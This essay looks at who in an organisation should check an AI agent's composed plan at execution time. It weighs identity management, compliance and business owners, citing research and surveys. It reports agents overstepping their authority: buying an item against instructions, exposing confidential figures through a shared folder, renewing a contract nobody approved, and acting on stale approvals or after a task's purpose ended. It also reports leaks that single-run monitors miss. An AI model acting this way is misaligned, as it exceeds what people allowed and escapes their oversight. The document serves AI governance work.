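# Who should check an AI agent's plan when it runs

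## What it means to check an agent's plan when it runs

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as sending payments or changing records. Companies use agents for insurance claims, financial reports, purchase orders and software releases, and they normally decide beforehand which systems an agent may reach, how much it may spend and which decisions need a person's approval. A runtime plan check is a decision made later, at execution time (the moment a step takes effect in a real system), about whether the agent's plan as a whole should still go ahead.

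Limits set before an agent runs can fail in two ways. The agent can combine steps that the rules allow individually into a result that nobody authorised. It can also act on an approval that was sound when given but no longer fits the facts. It is an open question who in an organisation should catch these failures, and it is hard to discuss without first knowing how an agent gets from a request to an action.

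### From a request to an action

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model picks the steps, their order and their number during the task. In ordinary business software, a programmer fixes the sequence in advance. The program surrounding the model gives it a list of tools, such as searching files, reading a record or sending a message. The model writes a structured request for one of them, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model takes that result into account when choosing the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts any such request as a tool call, whether it reads a calendar or transfers money, so harmless and dangerous steps go through the same mechanism.

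An agent's composed plan is the whole sequence of steps it puts together for a task, judged by their combined effect. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent asked for a quarterly report may read customer records, query a financial database, fetch competitors' prices from the web, draw charts and email the result. Given the same request the next day, it may do something else. Some systems have a separate planner that lays out the steps before an executor carries them out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that in others the plan is only implicit in what the model is about to write next. An organisation that runs such an agent has no document to inspect beforehand.

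An agent's plan can drift from the user's request, and its actions can drift from the plan. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interprets a request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, and translates the plan into tool calls, which end in a concrete operation with a specific amount and recipient. The task can change at every stage. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task.

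Agents also revise their plans as they run, which limits what approval of an early version can cover. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives two examples. After a failed step, an agent may try a recovery action that uses an allowed tool but affects every account instead of one, or it may replace the original goal with an easier one that sounds the same. Under the scheme in *HGC* (2026), an agent that changes the amount on a purchase order after a manager has approved it needs a new decision, because the manager approved a different order.

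Wu and colleagues define the execution boundary as the last point at which anyone or anything can refuse an action before it has an outside effect. After that, the organisation has to undo the action, if it can. There may be very little time to refuse. Tallam puts agents' actions at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds each, too fast for a person to read anything unless the agent stops and waits.

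### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Suppose a finance analyst asks an agent to summarise the confidential third-quarter report and put the summary where the project team can find it. The agent opens the report, as the analyst's role allows, and saves the summary in the project folder, where it has permission to write and files documents every day. An outside consultancy also has access to that folder, so it can now read the confidential figures. Company rules require a manager's approval before confidential material goes outside the company, and no manager has given it.

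The second step, saving a file in the project folder, was a breach only because of what the agent had read a minute earlier. If it had read the canteen menu instead, the same step would have been fine. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents on long tasks, includes a very similar scenario. A finance analyst may have the agent read and summarise a confidential report, but sharing it outside requires an approval that is missing from the file. Whether the last action is safe depends on the history as well as the request.

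Zhu and Wang reduce the problem to its smallest form. An agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version of the software, it may record a review, and it may send customer traffic to the selected version. What it may not do is send customers to a version that nobody has reviewed. Compare two runs:

- select the unreviewed version, record a review, send traffic to it;
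- select the unreviewed version, send traffic to it.

The last step is identical in the good run and the bad one. A checker with no memory of the earlier steps must make the same decision about that step in both runs. However good its rules for that step are, it will either block the good run or let the bad one through.

How often real agents do this depends heavily on the model. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on an openly available model 60 times, and in 22 runs it combined permitted steps into a breach of the user's consent. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that checked the combination of steps eliminated the breaches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, resisted every class of failure they tried. I take this as encouraging evidence about the model, but it doesn't show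 whether the controls work. Pandey and colleagues read it in much the same way, attributing the agent's safety to the model's behavior, since no monitor had caught anything.

They also describe a leak that even a careful reading of the whole plan would miss. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free or busy, but not why. Two weeks might have exactly the same free slots, but a busy block is a confidential job interview in one and a routine meeting in the other. If the assistant offers different times because of that difference, it leaks the reason, though neither offer looks suspicious on its own. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches none of these leaks. To catch them, whoever checks plans has to compare runs or accept some false alarms.

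### An approval that events overtake

The second failure can happen without an odd combination of steps. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer whose claims agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. Suppose the agent approves a claim for $4,800 at 9:00. At 11:30 a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior approval. The payment is due to go out at 14:00.

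The 9:00 approval has become a stale approval, one that was valid when given but no longer fits the facts, the rules or the approver's authority. Comparing the payment with the limit at 14:00 might not reveal the problem, because the amount may still be $4,800. Software can detect a stale approval by keeping a record of what the approval was based on, but someone still has to decide which changes matter and what happens to the payment in the meantime.

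Computer-security specialists call the general problem the gap between time of check and time of use, in which a program verifies something, then later acts as if it were still true. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 realistic agent tasks, each with at least two dependent steps, for cases where an earlier step read something and a later step assumed it had not changed. It found a possible gap in 56 of them. The study counted tasks where the gap could cause an error, not actual errors, and the proportion would be lower if it had included single-step tasks. Still, the result suggests that the gap is a normal feature of multi-step work.

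The gap can be very short, as when a web-browsing agent looks at a page and the model then works out what to click. The page can change in the meantime, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that the agent has no standard way to freeze it. In business processes, the gap more often runs to hours or days. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a request that is legitimate at 9:00 but no longer justified by 11:30, because the budget has changed or someone has cancelled the project. The approval is still technically valid.

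The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* applies the same idea to the person behind the agent, who may have had the right to delegate a task when it started but may have lost that right by the time the agent acts. Unlike a human employee, who stops after losing authority halfway through a job, an agent with no way to refer the matter to someone carries on.

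The main reason to check a plan when it runs is that an earlier check can't account for information that arrives later. A careful reader with the full plan at 10:00 could have spotted the finance-folder problem, but no one reading at 9:00 could have known about an estimate that arrived at 11:30.

### Four questions about a plan

The checker mainly asks whether the combined effect of the plan's steps matches the task, whether the facts behind the plan still hold, whether the approver has standing to approve it, and whether the effect can be undone.

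The finance-folder plan fails on the first question because the analyst wanted the project team to have a summary, and the plan also gave it to a consultancy. Answering this question requires knowing what the analyst meant, which may be more than the analyst wrote. Wu and colleagues concede that their own scheme can establish that an action fits a formal statement of intent, but not that the statement captures what the person wanted.

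The $4,800 claim passes on the first question because paying claims is the agent's job, but it fails on the second. Both failures can also happen together. If an administrator had opened the project folder to the consultancy at 10:01, the agent's plan would have become harmful a minute after the agent formed it.

The third question concerns business standing, which is the authority to make a given decision in a given case, as distinct from technical access to the tool that carries it out. Bhadane and colleagues illustrate it with an application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million, a value at which the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter's approval. The file lists three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines. The agent summarizes them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it based on that summary. The system accepts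 the approval because the junior underwriter has access, but the approval is invalid because they lack standing. A senior underwriter then reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval, but it becomes out of date when an inspector reports a fourth exception.

An agent can also lose standing because a fact changes. The claims agent lost it this way, since it had standing to decide a $4,800 claim but not a $7,200 one.

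If the answer to the last question is that nobody can undo the effect, that is a reason to be stricter about the other three questions, but not to refuse the plan, since plenty of proper business is irreversible. Bhadane and colleagues sort effects into reversible, compensable (a further action can make up for them) and irreversible. They would let a doubtful step run under observation if its effect is reversible or compensable, and send it to a reviewer if it is irreversible. A premature claim payment is probably compensable, because the insurer can top it up or try to recover it. The leaked figures are not really recoverable once someone at the consultancy has read them, even if the company deletes the file.

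A plan can pass all four questions and still be a poor decision. For example, the insurer may be paying a claim that a shrewder adjuster would have contested. The runtime plan check does not change who is responsible for judging whether a decision is good.

### Answering for the result, doing the check, stopping the agent

The question "Who is responsible for the agent?" covers several jobs. Being accountable means answering for the result, though definitions vary. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. They do find a minimal consensus that accountability means answering to people with a legitimate claim on the work, for what has already happened. Being responsible, in the sense used here, means doing the check, which has to happen before the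 step takes effect. Many organisations use a responsibility chart to record who performs each activity and who is accountable for it. In the claims example, a manager might be accountable for every payout, while a clerk or a program is responsible for comparing the approval with the file at 14:00.

Someone who checks an agent's plan can't necessarily stop the agent from carrying it out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, in which the action can still run after a reviewer rejects it, from a gate, which connects the reviewer's decision to something that blocks the action. Jarmak's advice is to "assign responsibility only where control exists". Yet the person who answers for the results and the people who can stop the agent may be different. A chart in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) assigns the emergency stop to the person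 who sets the agents' objectives and limits, along with a policy auditor and the chief information security officer. The business owner, the named manager who answers for the results of the process in which an agent works, is only consulted.

Several groups could plausibly be responsible for checking the plan. Security staff already run identity management, which establishes who or what is acting and which systems it may reach, but these permissions are little help in judging a sequence of steps. The compliance function interprets laws and internal rules, tests whether people follow them and keeps the evidence. The business owner knows what the process is for. The engineers on the operating team, who run the agents and the software around them, can build a control layer outside the agent. This software must permit each consequential action before it happens. An organisation can also set checkpoints,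 where the agent must stop until a person approves. Some would resist making any one person solely responsible for checking the plan. For regulated finance, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) divides the work: operating staff own the agents and the outcomes for customers, a separate risk function sets policy and challenges the operating staff, internal audit examines the controls independently, and the board remains accountable for how much risk the firm accepts.

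## What identity management and compliance decide, and whether they could take on the plan check

Identity and compliance staff already limit what people and software may do in an organisation, so they are obvious candidates to check an agent's plan. Whether either group could do it depends on what it knows when the plan runs and whether the new duty would interfere with its existing one.

### What each function decides

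Identity management begins with authentication, which confirms who or what is making a request. Authorisation follows, in which software compares the request with permissions that staff set earlier. Mukhija and Gupta (2026) write in *Beyond Human Identity* that identity systems are good at establishing who is asking for access and which permissions they hold. Staff grant access when employees join, change it when they move to another role and remove it when they leave. Managers also check from time to time whether employees still need their access.

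Agents make it harder to establish who is acting. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In 43% of organisations agents act through shared accounts, and in 31% they act under a human user's identity. Only 32% can very clearly tell agents' actions from people's. According to SecurityBrief US, Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, funded the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so it had an interest in finding gaps. Still, the problem matters for the plan check, because if several agents and a few employees share one account, nobody can reliably tell which steps belong to which plan.

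Much of the work of compliance staff is making rules precise. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that organisations write policy in ordinary language, so turning it into rules software can apply takes interpretation. In the finance-folder case, for instance, someone has to decide whether saving a file where a consultancy can read it counts as sending it outside the company. A compliance officer is well placed to settle that in advance, and to find out a month later whether anyone broke the rule.

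The plan check overlaps with both jobs, but it concerns one plan at one moment:

| | Identity management | Compliance function | Runtime plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Who or what is acting, and which systems may it reach? | Which rules apply, and did people and software follow them? | Should this plan still go ahead? |
| Moment | When staff grant access, and again at each request | Before a process starts, and in later tests | At execution time, before the step takes effect |
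| Evidence | Credentials, roles, delegation records, security signals | Laws, policies, approval records, samples of past cases | The task, the steps so far, the current facts, the approver's standing |
| Power to stop | Can refuse a request or revoke access, sometimes only for the whole agent | Usually advises or escalates, and can block some cases outright | Has to be able to hold or refuse the step |

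### A payment that every control permits

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The lapse would hold up the agent's work, so it tries to renew the subscription. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, and every component involved permits the payment. But the renewal is a new contract, and nobody authorised the agent to make one.

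An employee doing the same job would recognise a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because a renewal matches none of its rules. But the agent may infer that renewing the subscription is part of getting the invoices processed. OpenAI would limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments. I think that is right, but it relies on someone having recognised renewals as commitments. The vendor, amount and account number in the payment system might look the same for a renewal as for an ordinary bill.

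Tallam gives five reasons why existing access-control software cannot evaluate a plan. The software checks whether an actor may perform an action on a resource, one request at a time, and cannot represent a sequence of intended actions. It also keeps no memory between requests, so it can't apply a rule that an agent may not send messages outside after reading a confidential file.

Delegation causes two further problems. A person may give a task to a planning agent, which hands part of it to a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing software typically evaluates only the most recent caller, so it discards the information needed to tell whether the whole chain had authority to act. It also has no built-in way to reduce authority as it passes down the chain. An administrator can forbid particular actions, but can't simply specify that the second agent gets all of the planner's permissions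 except payments.

Tallam's remaining objection is that the software can only allow or deny a request. For the subscription, the most useful response is probably to hold the renewal, carry on with the invoices and ask someone authorized to sign contracts. Tallam wants software that can also alter a request, narrow the agent's permissions, wait for a condition or reverse an effect.

All five are limits of existing products, and engineers are already working around them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys research systems that do some of what Tallam asks for, including one that tracks an agent's history and budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Pandey and colleagues sort failures of combination into eight classes and find that a monitor with the fullest record of a single run could cover seven, all except the kind of leak they illustrate with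 the scheduling assistant.

But that monitor would need an extensive record, including what the user intended, what people consented to and whether delegated authority is still valid. For the monitor to catch the scheduling leak as well, someone would have to define which facts the agent's purpose allows it to reveal. This is fairly easy for a scheduling assistant, but Pandey and colleagues concede that it can require substantial human judgment for realistic workflows. Better software could apply that judgment quickly and consistently, but someone who understands the work has to supply it.

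### The permissions depend on the plan

Deciding which permissions to grant is also difficult. Security staff try to follow the principle of least privilege, granting only the access a task needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that the access an agent needs depends on how it chooses to do the task. Suppose a user asks for a report. The agent could process approved records on the company's own machines, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Using the outside service might require every permission in the second plan. A reviewer who saw only that plan would then find no permission to remove, and would approve much more access than the report required.

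Zhou and Zhang write the search for an acceptable plan in a form that can be simplified to:

π ∈ Π(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, Π(g) is the set of plans that achieve it well enough, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the agent currently has. Access software can check whether A(π) fits inside G. Whether π belongs to Π(g) depends on what counts as a good enough report, which is for whoever wanted the report to decide.

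Several plans may pass both halves. One might open sensitive files inside the company, and another might disclose less sensitive data to a supplier. Zhou and Zhang point out that neither is necessarily preferable under every policy, and suggest presenting the options with their trade-offs. If they are right, an identity team could show that both plans are allowed but not which one the company should prefer.

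Permissions can also lose their restrictions between the person who grants them and the system that enforces them. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential issued from it grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service can therefore validate the credential and still deliver the summary to Bob. Identity staff are well equipped to fix this problem, because the user has already made the business decision and the task is to preserve it.

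### The case for giving security staff the job

The best argument for giving the plan check to security and identity staff is that they already control the relevant systems. They can refuse requests, revoke credentials and isolate the machines that agents run on, and they keep the logs, so they could act on a bad plan as soon as they spotted it. The organisation would also avoid having to build a second set of controls.

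In Baron's survey, security was already the most common main owner of agents' identity and access, at 28% of organisations, ahead of development or engineering at 21% and IT at 19%. Only 9% named a dedicated identity team, and another 9% had no clear owner. The question was about access, so the results don't show that security staff are the best choice for judging plans.

A security analyst also has less incentive to be lenient than a claims manager or an engineer. A claims manager with a backlog has a reason to let doubtful payments through, and an engineer whose agent keeps stopping has a reason to loosen the limits. The analyst may be too cautious, since people are more likely to blame security staff for a leak than for a late payment, but some excess caution may be acceptable for irreversible actions.

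Access software also already does some of its work at execution time. Mukhija and Gupta point to the zero-trust model published by NIST, the US standards agency, in which software uses current information to decide whether to allow each request, instead of trusting anyone who is already inside the network. The model does not require the requester to be human. On this view, adding a plan check only means giving the software more facts for a decision it already makes.

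Mukhija and Gupta propose such an extension, which they call Runtime Identity Governance. Its five pillars are a verified identity for every agent, a record of delegation in which the authority passed on narrows at each step, a comparison of each privileged action with the agent's purpose, access decisions that consider current circumstances, and trust that changes with the agent's behaviour.

They divide the system into eight layers, which one of their examples illustrates. An agent registered to resolve billing disputes starts exporting customer records, apparently to analyse groups of customers. A registry lists the agent's owner and purpose. An identity provider has authenticated the agent, and a credential service has issued it a short-lived credential for its task. When the agent requests the export, an intent evaluation service compares the request with the registered purpose. A policy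 decision point then makes a decision based on that comparison, the agent's identity, the chain of delegation and risk signals from context providers. An enforcement point applies the decision before the export runs, and an audit layer records it.

The agent has permission to read the records, so a conventional access check could allow the export. Runtime Identity Governance could stop it, because exporting records for market analysis has nothing to do with billing disputes. It could also narrow the agent's permissions, require further verification or pause the agent until a person approves, which partly answers Tallam's objection about yes-or-no answers. This improves on conventional access checks and would catch agents that act far outside their jobs.

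### Whether purpose and context supply knowledge of the business

Mukhija and Gupta's motivating example is a harder test: the procurement agent whose request was legitimate at 9:00 and unjustified by 11:30. Suppose the company cancelled the project in between. The agent's registered purpose is to buy cloud infrastructure, and it is still doing that, so comparing the request with that purpose does not flag it. The context providers supply risk signals from cloud platforms, security tools and data-classification services. The access decision can also use location, device state, time and the sensitivity of the transaction. None of these inputs includes the project's cancellation.

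An engineer could add a feed from the project-management system to show when a project has been cancelled, but someone would still need to decide what follows from that. A cancelled project may need its servers for another month while staff move the data elsewhere, or the company may have promised the vendor a minimum term. Rules can cover the situations that people thought of in advance. For the others, the software can pause the purchase and refer it to a person, but if that person is a security analyst, they will probably have to call the business owner. Mukhija and Gupta want the registry to name a business owner for each agent, but they cite earlier survey research in which 51% of organisations reported no clear ownership of AI identities. In many of those organisations, the analyst may have nobody to call.

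The comparison would be more precise if it used the particular request instead of the agent's general purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines intent as the enforceable content of a request, as opposed to what the user has in mind. Software derives a limited record of what the agent may do for that request. The record can narrow the permissions administrators have set but can never widen them. This would have a decent chance of stopping the subscription renewal, since a request to process invoices doesn't include signing a contract. It would be less likely to stop the server purchase for the cancelled project, because the request to buy servers has not changed.

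*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that nobody can fully specify an agent's permissions in advance, and describes two ways to judge whether an action fits what the user wants. A language model can infer the user's intent, or people can express it through policies, approvals and limits on scope. Security staff could run the software for either approach, but they would still depend on the user, or on a model's guess, to know what the user wants.

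More context can make matters worse if software mistakes information for permission. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent allowed to send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, but the agent also retrieves a document containing a request to copy Bob. Both are relevant to the task, but the directory entry helps the agent do what the user allowed, while the request would extend the disclosure to someone the user never approved.

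Restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve this. Suppose the software asks whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only yes or no. A "yes" from someone without authority to release the draft is worthless, so the software also needs a record of who in the business has that authority. Identity staff can store that record. In the insurance example, they could have blocked the junior underwriter's approval if the underwriting department had given them the approval limits and kept them up to date. Part of the plan check can therefore move into the identity system if the business supplies the rules.

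### Valid credentials for work that should have stopped

The threat model from the Decentralized Identity Foundation helps separate the failures that identity staff can fix from those they can't. It describes five ways delegated authority can fail even when the technology works as designed, all of which get worse over time. The authority may be too broad, or too poorly recorded to trace. Software may fail to enforce it when the agent acts. Authentication may establish who is acting but not whether that actor should continue, and it may fail if an attacker takes over the agent's identity. The agent may also misinterpret a valid instruction.

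Security expertise is useful for several of them. In one deployed system, for example, software signed the permission and the request as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The designers fixed the flaw by putting a single signature on both. Security staff could also look for agents that combine several delegations to do more than any one of them was meant to allow, although the staff would need to know what the people who granted them intended.

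Two other failures, ghost execution and misinterpretation, are harder for them to detect. Ghost execution is the foundation's term for an agent that keeps acting on valid credentials after the purpose of its work has ended. An identity system may renew those credentials automatically without checking whether anyone still wants the task done. Short-lived credentials limit how long such an agent can continue, but only if the renewal process takes account of the task. The threat model compares misinterpretation to asking someone to buy milk and getting the wrong kind. The instruction was fine and the shopper was authorized to buy milk, so only the person who wanted it could easily have noticed the mistake.

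The foundation also wants software to take account of whether the person behind a task can still direct it. Its proposed states range from normal, through temporarily unavailable, impaired and unresponsive, to permanently incapacitated. Identity staff are well placed to handle one workplace case, because they are often among the first to hear when a manager who delegated a task leaves the company. It is much less clear how software should establish that someone is impaired, and the draft leaves open who would have the authority to decide.

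The threat model concludes that no component of current systems is explicitly responsible for checking whether an agent should still be running. The document is an editor's draft that reasons mainly from the design of access protocols, so it shows a gap in the standards but not how often the gap causes harm. It calls for standards bodies to define what software must check at execution time, but an organisation would still have to decide who supplies the answers to those checks.

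The same is true of the default for when software cannot confirm that the authority is current. The foundation recommends refusing the action, with deliberate exceptions for emergencies and for cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing. Choosing those exceptions means comparing, for example, the harm from a late insurance payment with the harm from a wrong one. Security staff can estimate the risk that someone has stolen a credential, but they aren't usually responsible for late claims.

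Their power to stop an agent also has limits. OpenAI warns that stopping a task and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending the task may leave a valid credential with another service, and revoking the credential does not stop work already under way. According to Zhou and Zhang, the effect of revocation depends on how far the action has gone. It can prevent a future read of a database, but once the agent has submitted a payment, the payment service has to cooperate to cancel it.

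Revocation can be too broad as well as too late. Disabling the invoice agent would stop the subscription renewal, but it would also stop every legitimate invoice queued behind it. In Baron's survey, 49% of organisations contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, and 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in. Only 33% change access policies in real time, according to SecurityBrief US.

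People may also be too slow to do the checking. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and detection and response took hours or even days. That is far too slow for an agent's actions, which is a reason not to rely on a security team to notice bad plans as they happen. Speed is less of a problem for security software that blocks actions automatically, but that software needs the right rules before the plan runs.

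### Whether compliance staff could take it on

Compliance staff know the rules better. A compliance officer would probably recognise the subscription renewal as a contract and know who may sign it. The officer would also know that a $7,200 insurance claim needs senior approval. But to stop the $4,800 payment at 14:00, the officer would also have to know that a revised estimate had arrived at 11:30. Compliance staff who mostly examine records afterwards have no particular reason to know the current facts of a case.

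If an organisation gave its identity management and compliance teams live access to claims files, contracts and project plans, they could make many of the decisions in a plan check, but they would lose some independence. People usually explain this loss with the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. The model separates the people who run a business from those who question and audit their work. The current official version, published on 8 July 2026 to replace an earlier paper, is on the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. Its full title is *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

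Marks quotes the new definitions in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. Managers, the first line, run the processes, set up the controls on them and answer for the risks. People in second-line roles advise the managers, monitor how they handle risk and question their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance and advice without taking on management's responsibilities. The 2013 version of the model listed compliance as an example of a second-line function. The new version gives no examples, but compliance still fits its description of the second line.

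On these definitions, the plan check looks like a first-line job, because deciding whether a particular payment should go out is part of operating the process. Specialists can help design the check and can question how well it works, but if they make the decision themselves, they are running the process they are supposed to monitor.

Suppose a compliance officer reviews the $4,800 payment at 14:00 and approves it. Three months later, the compliance department tests a sample of payments that includes this one. To report a breach, the department would have to report its own mistake, so the officer has a reason to read the rule generously. Even if the payment was proper, the board learns less from a clean result, because the department that made the decision also assessed it. Claims staff might also become less careful if they knew compliance would review every payment before it went out.

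In the model, this principle is strictest for internal audit. The IIA requires safeguards for auditors' independence when the head of internal audit takes on second-line work. Mims describes a looser condition for the second line, which should keep enough organisational separation to notice patterns and emerging risks. Compliance staff who occasionally make operational decisions could probably meet that condition, but a team that approved hundreds of payments a day would find it harder.

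Marks doubts that the new model is much use for drawing such boundaries. Marks argues that the definition of the second line has become so broad that many functions fit it, and some belong to two lines at once. Information security staff, for example, design and operate controls, which is first-line work, but they also advise and challenge others. This ambiguity helps the case for giving them the plan check, because they already make operational decisions and the check would change their position less than it would change that of compliance. But relabelling the lines would not remove the problem of assessing one's own decisions.

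Compliance can contribute a good deal without making the decision. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) stresses that for internal auditors "independence does not mean complete isolation", and the same should hold for compliance. Compliance staff can decide in advance which rule changes make an approval stale, advise on a difficult case while the agent waits, and test afterwards whether someone did the check.

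Compliance staff can also have a veto over narrow legal questions. In many banks, they already decide whether to release a payment that matches a name on a sanctions list. This works because the question is mainly legal and the compliance officer has the relevant facts, although someone outside the team should review those decisions. With the document-signing subscription, compliance can establish who may sign the renewal, but whether to pay for another year depends on whether the people who process the invoices still need the service.

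## The view that the business owner should decide

Supporters of this view argue that whether a plan is sound is a question about the business, so the manager responsible for the process should decide it. They generalise from cases such as the decision to renew the document-signing subscription. Someone has to know how many documents the invoice team still signs, whether another department already pays for a similar service, and how much a week without it would cost. The business owner probably knows, or knows whom to ask.

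### Agents as delegates

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper about agents in small and medium-sized companies, applies the idea department by department. An agent may prepare an invoice for validation, but finance owns the booking and payment. It may also draft a reply to a customer, but the service department owns the relationship. These departments made the decisions before the company used agents, and automating the preparatory work is no reason to move those decisions elsewhere.

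SEEK, a job-search company that runs about 50 AI services, reaches a similar conclusion in a case study for *Governance in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a Governance Institute of Australia publication that SEEK helped sponsor. SEEK argues that a company delegates work when it deploys an agent. A company governs a tool by testing it and managing access to it, but it governs a delegate by limiting its authority, supervising it and making someone responsible for the outcome. If that is right, the claims manager is the one who delegates work to a claims agent, because the work never belonged to the engineers who built the agent.

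Some public rules also favour a named person. In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals at financial firms responsible for parts of the business. When the financial regulator reviewed the future of AI in retail finance, no respondent argued for changing that model, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). Australian government agencies must register an accountable owner for each use of AI that their policy covers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* extends human accountability to decisions that agents make autonomously over several steps.

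But this accountability need not include checking the plan. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, the owner assesses the system's impact, monitors the system regularly and repeats the assessment when necessary. An owner could do all of this well without ever seeing a plan before it takes effect.

### Which decisions people keep

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), proposes how people and AI should share decisions. It draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The paper classifies decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer, and high when several answers are reasonable. Risk depends on how much damage a wrong decision would do and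 how hard it would be to reverse.

They also divide each decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. Acting includes gathering information, comparing options, authorising a step and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, answering for them and improving the system. Sebastian and colleagues allocate these activities differently for each type of decision, with examples from the telecommunications company One New Zealand:

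| Type of decision | Framing | Acting | Learning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (low ambiguity, low risk) | People set the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a process owner monitors patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential (low ambiguity, high risk) | People set the risk tolerance and limits | AI, while people monitor and handle exceptions | A risk owner with authority to change the AI | Upgrading a customer's phone plan |
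| Exploratory (high ambiguity, low risk) | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor | The people or teams using the AI | Generating campaign ideas |
| Strategic (high ambiguity, high risk) | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The runtime plan check belongs under acting, because it decides whether to authorise a step. For consequential decisions, such as insurance payments, people would set the limits beforehand and a risk owner would improve the agent afterwards. People also monitor the agent and handle exceptions during the run, but Sebastian and colleagues don't say that the owner is one of them, so the owner's role is clearer before and after the action than when it takes effect.

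It also classifies individual decisions, whereas a composed plan may contain several. In the finance-folder example, summarising a report and saving a file could each look routine, so a company might automate both and miss the disclosure. Sebastian and colleagues recognise that a decision can change type. Marketing teams at One New Zealand started by using agents to create content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which moves the work from exploratory to strategic. The company can see that change coming and rethink who should be in charge, but an agent can make a similar change within a single run by adding one step.

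The interviews show how executives at these companies think about allocating decisions, but not whether one allocation stops more bad plans than another. The interviewees were mainly technology, data, governance and strategy executives, who may know less about what happens when a particular payment looks wrong. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, a description of the centre's current research project, acknowledges that evidence on how to divide decisions between agents and people is limited.

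### Owners and stewards at One New Zealand

The company One New Zealand was running more than fifty agents in early 2026. It deploys an agent only if the agent has a named business owner, who is accountable for its outcomes and for what the company learns from them. Business units define each use of AI, while a central team is responsible for the data, the architecture and delivering the system. The owners monitor performance, refine the data, test accuracy and improve the agents over time.

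The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial records. A finance leader in the AI and data team worked with engineers to develop the agent and look after it day to day. Sebastian and colleagues report that this arrangement made coordination easier and sped up the work. It also meant that someone who understood the accounts was working alongside the people who could change the software.

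Most of this arrangement applies before or after the agent acts. The company names the owner before deployment, and the owner's listed duties concern how the agent performs over many cases. Suppose the reconciliation agent is about to post a wrong correction at 3 a.m. The chief financial officer will answer for the mistake but is probably asleep. The finance leader is more likely to recognise the error, but would need to be watching or receive an alert, and have the power to hold the correction. Sebastian and colleagues describe daily stewardship of the agent but don't mention this power.

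Other parts of One New Zealand's approach do apply when an agent runs. Its leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and it uses that rule to decide which customer interactions an agent may complete and which need a person. Marketing teams also review the audiences that agents select before a campaign launches. This is close to a runtime plan check by the business, since the people who want the campaign can reject the audience before any customer receives a message. But the teams may give the agent more autonomy as they gain confidence in it, and then the check would depend on the limits they had set.

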